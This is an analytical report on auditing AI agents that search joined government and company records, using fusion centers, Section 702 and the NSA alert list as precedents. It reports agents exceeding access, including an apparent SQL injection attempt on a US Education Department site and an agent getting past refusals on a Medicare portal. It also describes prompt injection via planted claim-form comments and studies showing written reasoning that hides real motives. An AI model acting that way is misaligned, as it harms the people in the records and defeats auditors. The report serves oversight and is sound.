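# Auditing AI agents on joined government and enterprise records: lessons from fusion centers and bulk-data programs

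## Background: joined records, their overseers and the agents now using them

Data fusion is the joining of records that different bodies collected for different purposes, so that someone can search or analyse them together. The joined data may sit in one store or in several that a single search can reach. Governments have built such systems for decades, and companies do much the same when they link sales, personnel and support records. Both have begun using AI agents on these systems. The agents are programs built on large language models that search and read records over many steps with little human direction. Auditing such an agent means establishing what it looked up, about whom, and whether the rules allowed it. Inspectors, courts and legislatures have long asked the same questions about human analysts, notably in two US settings: the state and local intelligence offices known as fusion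 centers, and the foreign surveillance program known as Section 702.

### What joining adds

A benefits office lists who receives housing support and who declared that they live alone. A labor department holds the wages that employers report each quarter, and a motor vehicle agency holds addresses with the date of every change. A search across all three sets of records finds in seconds that a claimant who declared herself single shares a flat with a man on a good salary, which no single set shows. The same search finds every similar case in the state.

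The same search also reveals things nobody was looking for. Another claimant changed her address in March, her wages stopped two weeks later, and her new address is a building that a domestic violence shelter uses. No office recorded that she fled, but anyone who can search the joined data can work it out, including a former partner who works at one of the agencies. Joining records also produces errors that no single file contains. The well-paid man in the first case may have moved out a year ago without telling the motor vehicle agency.

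The case for joining records is nonetheless strong, and in the United States it rests heavily on the attacks of September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up to investigate the attacks, reported in 2004 that agencies had separate pieces of information about the plot but had not put them together. The CIA knew by March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of the future hijackers, had flown to Los Angeles, but the government did not add him to its watchlist until August 2001. The commission blamed a culture in which each agency released information only to those who could prove they needed it, and recommended that agencies have a duty to share information instead.

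The other main argument for joining records is preventing fraud. In January 2025 the US Treasury reported that five months of access to the Social Security Administration's full file of deaths had let it stop or recover about $31 million in payments to dead people. Two months later President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". It directed agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records, to let agencies share and consolidate them, and to seek data from state programs that receive federal money. Some of the separation that the order treats as a source of waste was deliberate. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars a federal agency from passing a person's records to another agency without that person's consent unless one of the act's exceptions applies.

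### Fusion centers

Most of today's roughly 80 fusion centers opened after 2001. States and large cities own and run them, often through the state police, while the Department of Homeland Security provides grants, staff and access to federal networks. A typical center collects reports of suspicious activity from police and the public, criminal case files, driver and vehicle records, federal intelligence bulletins and data from commercial brokers. Its analysts answer requests from local detectives and write reports that they share with federal agencies and other states.

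Oversight of fusion centers, like their funding, is split between state and federal governments. State auditors and legislatures oversee the center itself, while federal inspectors oversee the federal grants and staff, so no single body oversees the whole operation. A Senate subcommittee investigated the centers in 2012 and found little counterterrorism value in the reporting it reviewed.

### Section 702

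Section 702 is far better documented, because a court has to approve it every year. It is part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Title I of that law requires the government to show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 to remove that requirement for foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, along with rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the collected communications. If the court approves, the government may for up to a year order American phone, email and cloud companies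 to hand over the targets' communications. The court does not rule on individual targets.

The National Security Agency (NSA) does the targeting under Section 702. According to the intelligence agencies' guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, three NSA analysts check each proposal, and the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center each receive a small share of the results relevant to their work. The program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to an Office of the Director of National Intelligence figure cited by the community news site anoni.net in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

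No target may be an American or anyone inside the United States. But targets write to Americans, and those messages are stored with the rest. The agencies call this incidental collection and acknowledge in their guide that they have never managed an accurate estimate of its extent. An analyst can then search the stored messages with an American's phone number or email address. Such a search is called a U.S. person query, and "U.S. person" also covers permanent residents, American companies and many associations. The FBI counted 119,383 of these queries in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. In its official statistics, the government described the 2025 rise of about a third as a slight increase.

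Part of the fall followed reforms that the FBI adopted after the surveillance court documented improper searches. Congress wrote these reforms into law in 2024. One small change requires FBI staff to actively select Section 702 data before a search reaches it, which guards against analysts accidentally searching intercepted messages. To an analyst, joined data can look like just another source that a search includes by default.

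The central legal dispute about the program is whether searching data the government already holds is a new intrusion. The agencies argue that a query acquires nothing, since it only retrieves what the government lawfully collected from a foreign target. A federal appeals court disagreed in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident who was arrested in 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey and who pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), the court upheld the collection but held that each query must be reasonable in its own right under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It mattered to the judges who was searching which database. They saw an FBI agent's search of the bureau's own files as similar to ordinary police work, but the same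 agent searching a much larger database, built by other agencies for foreign intelligence, raised questions they could not settle on the evidence before them.

The appeals court sent the case back, and in 2025 the trial court ruled that such queries presumptively need a warrant. The searches had gone on for months, with no emergency that applying for a warrant would have made worse. The court still declined to exclude the evidence, because the agents had followed the rules of the time in good faith. A second appeal was pending in March 2026. In 2024, the surveillance court had reached the opposite conclusion, that the procedures it approved satisfy the Constitution without a warrant. Opponents of a warrant rule also have a practical objection, because an agency often runs a U.S. person query as its first step in looking into a threat, when it may not yet have probable cause.

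### A lapsed law that still operates

Section 702 of FISA was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, along with the rest of Title VII. Congress had let it run to its expiry date, extended it twice for short periods that spring, and then failed to agree on a longer renewal.

Collection continued after the lapse because the 2008 act keeps any order or directive in force at repeal valid until its own expiry date, and the surveillance court had approved new certifications on March 17, 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group that favors a warrant rule, concluded in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) that the program could therefore run for another nine months. It cited a 2008 case in which Yahoo refused to obey a directive during a gap between statutes and the court ordered the company to comply. A company that refuses today risks fines of $250,000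 a day or more, while one that complies keeps its protection from lawsuits. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said in an interview for WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* that the lapse was no "horrific risk," but he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could reduce to zero.

The directives remain in effect, and so does oversight. Title VII still applies to every order in force, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and the court keeps its authority over those orders.

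Congress had not renewed FISA Section 702 as of December 4, 2026. The intelligence chiefs and the Attorney General had urged renewal in a November letter to Congress, and supporters hoped to attach an extension to the annual defense bill before the new Congress is seated. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on both intelligence committees backed a quick renewal, while Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the program, opposed renewal without major reforms. On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups objected to attaching any extension to the defense bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported that the question was still open on November 18.

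If Congress does not act before March 17, 2027, the government will generally need an individual court order for each new target. Each agency will keep the messages already gathered until its deletion schedule requires their removal. The Congressional Research Service expected that, after an expiry, officials would probably need individual court orders to search those messages for information about Americans.

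### The overseers

Four outside or semi-independent bodies recur in the history of these systems. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside each federal agency. The law protects their independence, and they report to both the agency's head and Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, can examine programs across the government and recommend changes but cannot impose them. The federal judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court review surveillance requests, mostly in secret and with only the government present, although the court must appoint outside advisers for its yearly review of Section 702. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created on the 9/11 Commission's advice, reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on rights. It lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic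 members.

Much of the routine checking happens closer to the analysts. At least every two months, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence review each agency that holds raw Section 702 data.

### Agents, runs and logs

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns some of that output into actions. For example, a user types an instruction to find housing claimants who may have an undeclared earner at home. The software passes it to the model with a list of available tools, such as a search of the wage file. The model replies with a tool call, which is a single request to outside software, such as to search the wage file for a particular name over certain dates. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another tool call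 or a final answer.

A run is everything from the instruction to the final output. A one-sentence instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the user may see only the final output.

A log is a record of events that software writes as they happen. Two kinds matter for an agent that uses joined data. The software that operates the agent writes the agent log, which can hold the user's instruction, each tool call and each result, in order. The database writes the data-store log, which lists the reads and writes that reached the database, whoever sent them. Each log can fill a gap in the other. The agent log shows why a search took place, but the team that runs the agent usually controls it. The data-store log is independent of that team, but it may show only that a service account read 40 rows at 2:14 a.m., not who requested the search or why.

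In an audit, someone other than the person who did the work compares such records with the rules. Under Section 702, for example, the Justice Department must use the FBI's logs to audit every U.S. person query the bureau makes, within 180 days of the search. This requires a log that captures every query, a definition of what counts as one, and a written rule to judge it against. To audit an agent, an organisation has to build all three.

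### Agents already at work

Companies have moved fastest, because office software already joins their records. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant, draws on the emails, chats, calendars and documents its user has permission to open. In March 2025 Microsoft announced Researcher, a Copilot agent that works through that material over several steps and can reach outside systems such as Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records. That September the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing arm, announced a deal that gave agencies on Microsoft's top government license, including some that hold records on the public, up to a year of Copilot for free.

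Palantir, whose software joins records for police forces, armies and manufacturers, has sold a platform for language models since 2023. According to its documentation, customers can give an agent tools to query the joined records and tools to change them. Audits matter more when an agent can change records, because it can introduce errors that later users will take for fact.

Law enforcement began with the narrower task of searching and summarising investigators' reports. In March 2024, the Department of Homeland Security announced that its investigative arm, Homeland Security Investigations, would test a language model for this purpose. Even a summary can bring a named person to the attention of an investigator who never asked about them. The NSA also uses automation to check its own analysts. The agencies' guide to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* describes a mix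 of human review and machine learning that checks queries after analysts have run them.

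## How an agent's use of records differs from an analyst's

Most rules for auditing searches of joined data assume that a person types each search. Suppose instead that a housing investigator tells an agent to find claimants who may have an undeclared earner at home. The agent can search benefit, wage and address records, and the county has 12,000 claimants who declared that they live alone.

### One run, step by step

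An auditor of human searches expects a case number, a named employee and a reason for each search. Here one sentence from the investigator, which names nobody, has to justify every search in the run. The software also gives the model standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and notes from earlier runs. An office might write into the standing instructions that the agent must never open the file of anyone at a protected address, but often nothing enforces such a rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of agents' rule files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software.

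Next the model usually writes a plan: list the claimants, find other adults at each address, look up those adults' wages. Analysts plan mostly in their heads, so auditors can usually judge only their searches. Auditors can read the agent's plan, but the agent can change it after any result without a supervisor's approval.

When a person searches the database, its log should record a user name, a time and a search term. The agent may search through a shared service account, and the model picks the search terms, so the investigator may never have seen them. The agent can also fetch all 12,000 addresses with one query, so an auditor who looks for misuse by counting queries would mistake it for a light user.

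The search results then enter the agent's context, which is the text the model receives as input for its next output. An auditor may know which records appeared on an analyst's screen, but not which ones the analyst read. With an agent, the software can keep an exact copy of what the model received at each step, though the copy doesn't show which records affected a given choice. Records can stay in the context long after the search that fetched them, so an address from the third step may affect a choice at the two-hundredth.

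When an agent's context fills up, the software may replace the older part with a summary written by a model. An analyst's case notes serve the same purpose, but an analyst with poor notes can still look up the rules, whereas an agent's summary may replace the rules themselves. Shah and Kathrotia report that, on a test suite called ConPACT, summarising tools kept an average of only 17% of the constraints users had set, while copying the constraints out in a separate pass preserved most of them. If a summary omits an instruction to skip protected addresses, the agent may breach it later in the run, and an auditor would need both the instruction and the summary to explain why.

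Some agents also save notes for later runs. An auditor can read these notes, unlike an analyst's memory, but they keep personal data outside the database it came from. When the software merges the notes, it can keep a claim but drop the limits on its use. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. For example, a neighbor's unverified tip that a claimant has a partner could reappear months later as fact.

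When an analyst asks a colleague for help, the request usually leaves a record, and the colleague searches under a separate login and can ask what the search is for. An agent may hand part of its work, such as checking the wages of everyone at 300 addresses, to a second agent. The second agent starts with whatever the first one passed on, which may leave out the purpose or the restrictions, and its searches may be logged separately.

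Finally, the agent gives the investigator a list of 30 households out of 12,000. An auditor would normally ask the author of a report like this which files they opened and why. The investigator cannot answer because they saw only those 30 households. The people the agent examined and dropped appear only in the logs.

### Volume, and OpenAI's agents on government websites

An agent can make far more requests for records than its task seems to need. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on June 17, 2026, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights statistics from schools. The agents were apparently trying to find which of four southern states had the most school counselors per student reported as a victim of racial harassment, a question from a public benchmark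 for web research. Although nobody seems to have asked them to hack anything, they tried a basic SQL injection, a request with added code meant to make a database return rows that its filters would exclude. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no case in their data of agents reaching non-public information.

The researchers, working with the AI evaluation lab Transluce, reconstructed this from a Portuguese web archive through which the agents had sent their requests. In the 40 seconds before the injection attempt, the agents had entered unusual state numbers, including 0, -1 and 999. Cable and colleagues could not establish why without the agents' reasoning. A database owner with only a data-store log would have the same difficulty.

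Transluce found that the agents appeared to come from OpenAI, which was already reviewing its agents' use of the internet during training and evaluation. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with government websites in unexpected ways (Huamani and Burke, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). The models had read Census Bureau data and public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites. OpenAI said it found no use of the commission's credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to its systems. The incidents took place without the company's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked" (Ruskin, *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected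 Ways' With Government Sites*, 2026). The Education Department learned of the injection attempt from the researchers more than three months after it happened, and found no effect on its website or databases.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that in June an OpenAI agent had got around repeated refusals and reached non-public files on a portal for Medicare statistics. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's archived code had directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have just followed it. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs, which could help settle the dispute.

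These agents were working on the open web, and OpenAI says most of the activity it has reviewed was routine research. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent inside a benefits office would overstep.

### Inference, planted instructions and deterrence

Auditors of human searches often look for access to sensitive fields, such as a medical code or a sealed case. An agent can infer an equally sensitive fact, such as a claimant having fled to a shelter, without opening any of those fields. An analyst could draw the same conclusion from the joined records, but an agent can do it for every claimant on the list. Because each read is permitted, the data-store log shows nothing wrong. The inference is recorded only if the model writes it down.

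Records also contain text written by outsiders, including claim forms, emails and tips. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in such text so that a model will follow them. A claimant could write in a comment box that any automated reviewer should mark the file as verified, or should look up a neighbor's wages and add them to the reply. An analyst would see a strange comment, but a model receives the comment and its user's instruction as text in the same context and does not reliably distinguish between them.

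In InjecAgent, a 2024 test cited by Shah and Kathrotia, an agent followed planted instructions in about a quarter of cases. Later models may resist such instructions better. In another experiment they cite, a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks. After an attack like this on joined records, the logs could show an authorised agent making a permitted search. An auditor would need the retrieved text to discover that the user never asked for that search.

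Audits of people also work partly by deterrence. Analysts know that searching for an ex-partner can get them fired or prosecuted. An operator can only retrain, restrict or switch off an AI agent, so the deterrent has to fall on the people who instruct and configure it. Punishing them is harder to justify when they never saw the search.

A second agent also does not necessarily provide a second check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) studied teams of agents on software and consulting tasks and found that they could act less safely than a single agent. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring or deflecting problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. Three agents reviewing a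 search may therefore not provide the protection that the NSA expects from three analysts reviewing a target.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Several oversight systems require analysts to write down why they ran a search. Agents produce plenty of such explanations, since many models write out their reasoning before they act. But this text may leave out the actual reason for the action.

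*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses the information they use. Two models answered multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. When they switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For a hint telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% and 19%. An auditor relying on the reasoning would have missed most of the cases in which the models used an answer they had been told was accessed without authorization.

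Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models to compare two things without planting any hints, then asked the reverse question. They counted the pairs in which a model contradicted itself and argued plausibly for both answers. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. The evaluation group METR repeated Anthropic's design in 2025 with hints that took several steps to decode, and found that models almost always wrote out how they used them.

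A model's written reasoning thus seems most dependable when the model needs it to work something out. In records about people, the improper influence may be a surname or a nationality, which can affect a model's answer without such reasoning, so the written reasoning may not reveal it. The models tested were also from 2025, and the reasoning of newer ones may be more or less dependable.

Analysts give false reasons too, but an investigator can interview them and compare their accounts. A model asked about a finished run generates new text based on whatever part of the log it is shown. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the surrounding software, rather than the model, write the audit record. An auditor can still test a stated reason against the searches. If only housing fraud appears in an agent's reasoning while its searches keep returning to one family, the auditor can report the mismatch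 as a finding.

### What is easier to check

In other respects an agent is easier to audit than a person. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent records. Agent logging tools can capture the inputs and results of each operation, the permissions in force, any reasoning the model exposes and the messages between agents. No employer has a comparable record of what an analyst read and thought between two searches.

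An auditor can sometimes also replay an agent's run. If the context was saved, the auditor can remove one record, send the rest to the same model again, and see whether the next search changes. If removing a claimant's nationality makes the agent stop investigating her, the auditor has evidence of its influence that no interview with an analyst could provide. The auditor must repeat the test many times because the model's output varies. The test also requires saved search results, since the database will have changed, and a provider that still offers the same version of the model.

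Even a complete copy of the text may not be enough to reproduce an agent's decision, because servers can keep intermediate calculations to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which leftovers from an abandoned step changed a decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Existing logs also tend to omit information they could include. When researchers ran one set of agent logs through a program that checks for rule violations, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Finding the cause of a failure is hard too. On a benchmark of failures by teams of agents, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

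### The NSA alert list

The closest precedent for an agent that searches by itself is an automated process that the NSA ran on Americans' phone records. Starting in May 2006, the surveillance court let the NSA collect call records in bulk under a part of FISA separate from Section 702. Nearly all the records concerned people who weren't under investigation, so the court allowed searches only with phone numbers for which the NSA had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorist groups named in the court's orders.

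The NSA already had a tool for deciding which records to look at first. Every day it compared incoming data with an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts, and notified them of any match. The software then traced a matching number's contacts through the stored records only if the number had met the court's standard. Staff could consider the other matching numbers for approval. On January 15, 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had approval, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009). The agency had been comparing thousands of unapproved numbers with the bulk data daily for more than two and a half years.

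The NSA's lawyers had agreed to this in advance. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) explains their reasoning. The court's orders restricted access to "archived data", which at the NSA normally meant data already stored in the analysts' databases, so the lawyers concluded that the rule did not cover comparing records as they arrived. The court replied that this interpretation "strains credulity", because the NSA could have made the restriction "merely optional" by choosing where and when to store records.

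The court had not known, because the reports it received were wrong. In the first, in August 2006, the NSA stated that every foreign number on the list met the standard. The NSA lawyer who drafted it had asked colleagues to check its accuracy, but nobody corrected the mistake. The agency repeated it in later reports until December 2008, when it gave the size of the list as 27,090, a figure that came from a different list. The agency told the court that no one had a complete technical understanding of the system.

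Justice Department lawyers learned how the process worked at a briefing on January 9, 2009, and notified the court six days later. The NSA tried to rebuild the list with only approved numbers, loaded the wrong list, and shut the process down on January 24. It then reviewed all 275 reports it had issued from the phone records and found that none had started from an unapproved number, although in one case the approval came only after the alert. The government argued that its fixes made further court action unnecessary. The court disagreed, partly because the violations went beyond the alert list. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising which data they were searching. The NSA then made analysts switch on access to those records deliberately, much as Congress later required of the FBI, but two analysts still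 used 280 unapproved numbers that winter. In February 2009, the agency discovered a second automated tool that had also been running unapproved numbers since 2006.

The alert list followed a fixed procedure, and its written description showed that unapproved numbers were on the list. A lawyer who read it closely could have caught the problem before the first comparison. But an agent chooses its searches during the run, so a lawyer cannot approve a list of them beforehand. The software may also scan thousands of records to select a few for the model, and its builders may regard that scan as preparation rather than a search, as the NSA did.

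The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court concluded that the program's privacy rules had "never functioned effectively". It let collection continue but required the government to get court approval for each intelligence search, except where a life was in imminent danger. The government promised that lawyers at both the NSA and the Justice Department would approve any automated query process before it started. The NSA told the court of several more instances of mishandling in September 2009 (Homan and Kincaid, 2014).

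## Fixing the permitted purpose before records are joined

The surveillance court could count the NSA's violations because its orders set a definite condition for each search, reasonable suspicion about the phone number. Fusion centers have never had a common mission. No single law created the network or defined its purpose, as the Brennan Center for Justice noted in its 2022 report *Ending Fusion Center Abuses*. The centers wrote their own mission statements and soon widened them. This gradual widening, known as mission creep, can leave an auditor unable to identify any search that breaks the rules.

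### From terrorism to "all hazards"

The federal government promoted fusion centers as a way to share information about terrorism, but many local agencies saw too little threat of it to take part. To attract them, the centers extended their work to "all crimes", and then to "all hazards" as they recruited health agencies, emergency managers and companies. Milton Nenneman, a Sacramento police lieutenant who surveyed California's centers for a master's thesis, found that terrorist activity was usually insufficient to support a center that handled nothing else. Analysts needed other cases to keep up their skills and interest, according to an extract in the Federation of American Scientists' *Fusion Centers Face “Insufficient” Terrorist Activity*.

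In a 2017 survey by the Department of Homeland Security, 94% of fusion centers listed counterterrorism among their top five priorities, but only 16% of their analysts specialized in it. The Brennan Center for Justice, which cites these figures, argues that such a broad mission makes it nearly impossible for overseers to judge whether a center's actions are necessary or appropriate. The mission can also grow without any decision by the center. For instance, when a state makes abortion a crime, helping someone obtain one becomes a matter for an "all crimes" center.

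Congress had notice of the problem as early as 2008, when the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers* presented more than 30 options, including a national strategy that would state what the federal government expected of the centers and how to measure their performance.

### The 2012 Senate investigation

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years examining what fusion centers produced. Its staff read internal DHS documents, interviewed officials and reviewed 610 draft intelligence reports that the centers sent to DHS between April 1, 2009 and April 30, 2010. Reviewers at DHS headquarters cancelled 188 of the drafts, or 31%, mostly because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking privacy and civil liberties rules. Terrorism was the reason for the program, but reviewers cancelled drafts about it at a higher rate than the others.

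One cancelled draft concerned a Muslim community group's list of ten recommended books, four of which were by people listed in a federal counterterrorism database. A reviewer objected that the department could not report on someone's writings just because the author was in the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized*. The objection stopped the report, but only after an analyst had matched the names and written up the result, and DHS kept copies of cancelled drafts.

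The subcommittee found no report that uncovered a terrorist threat and no case where a center helped disrupt an active plot. It also checked successes that officials had claimed. Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano had said a center near Denver played the key role in the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The subcommittee found that the center had checked a few public databases and answered questions from the press. State troopers assigned to the center did important work, but they also worked with the FBI and would have done the same work without a fusion center.

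DHS could not say how much federal money had gone to fusion centers. Its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion, partly because states decided how to divide their homeland security grants. Without a reliable cost figure or an agreed purpose, nobody could determine whether the program was worth the money.

### The centers' defenders

DHS called the report out of date and misleading. The department said the investigators had relied on data two to three years old, refused to look at relevant intelligence, and listed many faults that it had already fixed. Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full Senate Homeland Security Committee, also rejected the main finding. He said the centers had generated hundreds of tips and leads for current FBI investigations, according to Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms* (2012). He faulted the investigators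 for ignoring the finished intelligence reports written in Washington from the centers' raw material.

The committee's senior Republican, Susan Collins, was more welcoming. In the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Senator Collins’ Statement on Fusion Centers Report*, she praised the centers' work with local police but called the investigation an important contribution and asked DHS for clearer budgets and performance measures. In *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, Kara Dansky (2012) of the American Civil Liberties Union nevertheless treated the committee as a whole as having denounced the report. She objected that the committee's defense of the centers did not address the findings on civil liberties or DHS's failure to name one attack that a center had prevented.

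Police organisations defended the "all crimes approach". Thomas O'Reilly, who had run the Justice Department's program for reporting suspicious activity, thought it unrealistic to judge fusion centers on counterterrorism alone. He compared them to an interstate highway that the government builds from Maine to Florida knowing that local drivers will use it for short trips.

DHS had a fair point about the age of the evidence, and Lieberman's tips may have had results that the investigators did not look for. But a tip that opens an investigation is weak evidence of value until someone knows how the case ended. A Los Angeles police commander who told the Los Angeles Times that his regional center produced "occasionally gold nuggets" did not know whether any of the cases he cited had led to a conviction. Better data could not have settled the argument anyway, because the two sides were judging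 the centers by different purposes. Solving a burglary is a success if a center's purpose is to fight "all crimes" but a diversion if its purpose is counterterrorism.

### Monitoring protest

The harm of a vague purpose is clearest in fusion centers' reports on political activity. During the racial justice protests of 2020, the fusion center in Austin, Texas, searched social media for events that Black Lives Matter organizers were hosting. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, the fusion center wrote intelligence reports on a Juneteenth celebration, a meditation circle and candlelight vigils, and shared them with the CIA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, among others. For Oregon's fusion center, a sheriff's office tracked attendance at a rally against a gas pipeline while acknowledging a "lack of criminal nexus".

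The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter control of fusion centers, and it drew its examples from leaks, lawsuits and press reports, which tend to bring out the worst cases. The examples don't establish how often centers monitor protests, but they do show that a mission statement does little to limit this monitoring, since a center can justify watching any large gathering as a potential hazard.

Restoring the original counterterrorism mission would not necessarily solve this, because officials can change what counts as terrorism. On September 22, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order designating antifa, a loose movement of anti-fascist activists, as a domestic terrorist organization. Three days later, he issued a broader memorandum on political violence. Within about a month, the Southeast Florida Fusion Center sent police a confidential bulletin on antifa. Sledge (2026) reported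 in *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* that the bulletin cited right-wing social media accounts among its sources, named the National Lawyers Guild as antifa's legal representative and described inflatable animal costumes as propaganda. The White House called its approach a new law enforcement strategy against organized political violence. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report sharply critical of the administration, argued that the order and the memorandum had redefined terrorism and drawn resources away from lethal threats.

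In July 2026, the fusion center in Orange County, California warned police that extremists might see city council meetings about Flock license plate cameras as a desirable target, though it reported "no specific and credible threats". Its list of possible safety risks included coordinated chanting and speakers who refused to give up the podium, according to Bot Mutiny's *Orange County Fusion Center Warned Police to Watch Anti-Flock Council Meetings* (2026), which summarised a report by the news site 404 Media. Police have good reason to prepare for violence at a heated meeting, but here a surveillance body was directing their attention to people who oppose surveillance. Because the center's mission covered "all hazards", an auditor had no ground to object. Patel (2026) argued in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* that a presidential order had turned the wider system of police cooperation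 built after September 11 against the administration's opponents.

### Purpose limitation in law

Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The US Privacy Act applies a version of this rule to federal agencies. The act's consent rule has a large exception for a "routine use". To rely on it, an agency publishes a Federal Register notice describing who may receive the records and why, and gives the public 30 days to comment. Many agencies' notices include a general permission to pass on records that suggest a violation of law.

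The act requires a routine use to be compatible with the purpose of the original collection, but it doesn't say how close the two must be. In a 1989 case about Navy investigators who had sent a man's file to his civilian employer, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the reasons for collecting and disclosing the record. Four years later, the appeals court in Washington suggested that a disclosure might be compatible as long as it did not frustrate the original purpose. The choice of test affects which records agencies can join. Sending a housing agency's address list to the police would probably fail the Philadelphia test, but it could pass the looser one because the agency can still pay housing benefits.

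Congress added stricter rules for some data fusion in 1988. When a federal agency compares sets of records by computer to check eligibility for federal benefits or to recover payments, it generally needs a written matching agreement. The agreement must state the purpose and legal authority, the expected results, the data elements, the approximate number of records, and the start and end dates. A board inside the agency must approve the agreement, which lasts up to 18 months with a possible one-year extension. Before cutting off a benefit, the agency must also verify the match independently and give the person a chance to contest it. This protects a claimant whose well-paid former partner still has the claimant's address on his license.

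A matching agreement is close to what an agent's auditor needs, but the law requires one only in certain cases. The law exempts some law enforcement and statistical work, and it does not cover a county that compares its own list with state wage records if no federal records are involved. Its drafters also had in mind a comparison between known lists, whereas an agent may decide partway through a task that it needs a third list.

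European law relies more on judging each new use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars further use that is incompatible with them. Unless the person consents or a suitable law authorises the new use, the organisation must weigh five factors:

- the link between the old and new purposes
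- the context of collection, including the person's relationship with the organisation
- the sensitivity of the data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption

In 2013, under the law that preceded the GDPR, Europe's data protection regulators advised that phrases such as "marketing purposes" and "future research" were usually too vague to count as specified purposes. The compatibility test can't work if the original purpose is vague, because almost any new use would be compatible with it. Police work comes under a separate directive, which lets authorities reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate.

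The Dutch government's SyRI system joined records from many agencies to identify people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. The law let it use 17 categories of data, and the government's legal advisers had warned that hardly any personal data fell outside them. In 2020, a court in The Hague accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim but struck down the law as a breach of the right to private life. It found the system too opaque for anyone to check.

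### Making "prevent fraud" testable

Suppose the county's housing office authorizes its agent to "prevent fraud". The agent looks up a claimant's wages, then her sister's address, then the court records of the man who reported her. The sister might be hiding the claimant's partner, and the informant might have a grudge that makes his tip unreliable. Every lookup has some connection to fraud, so an auditor couldn't report a violation even with a perfect log.

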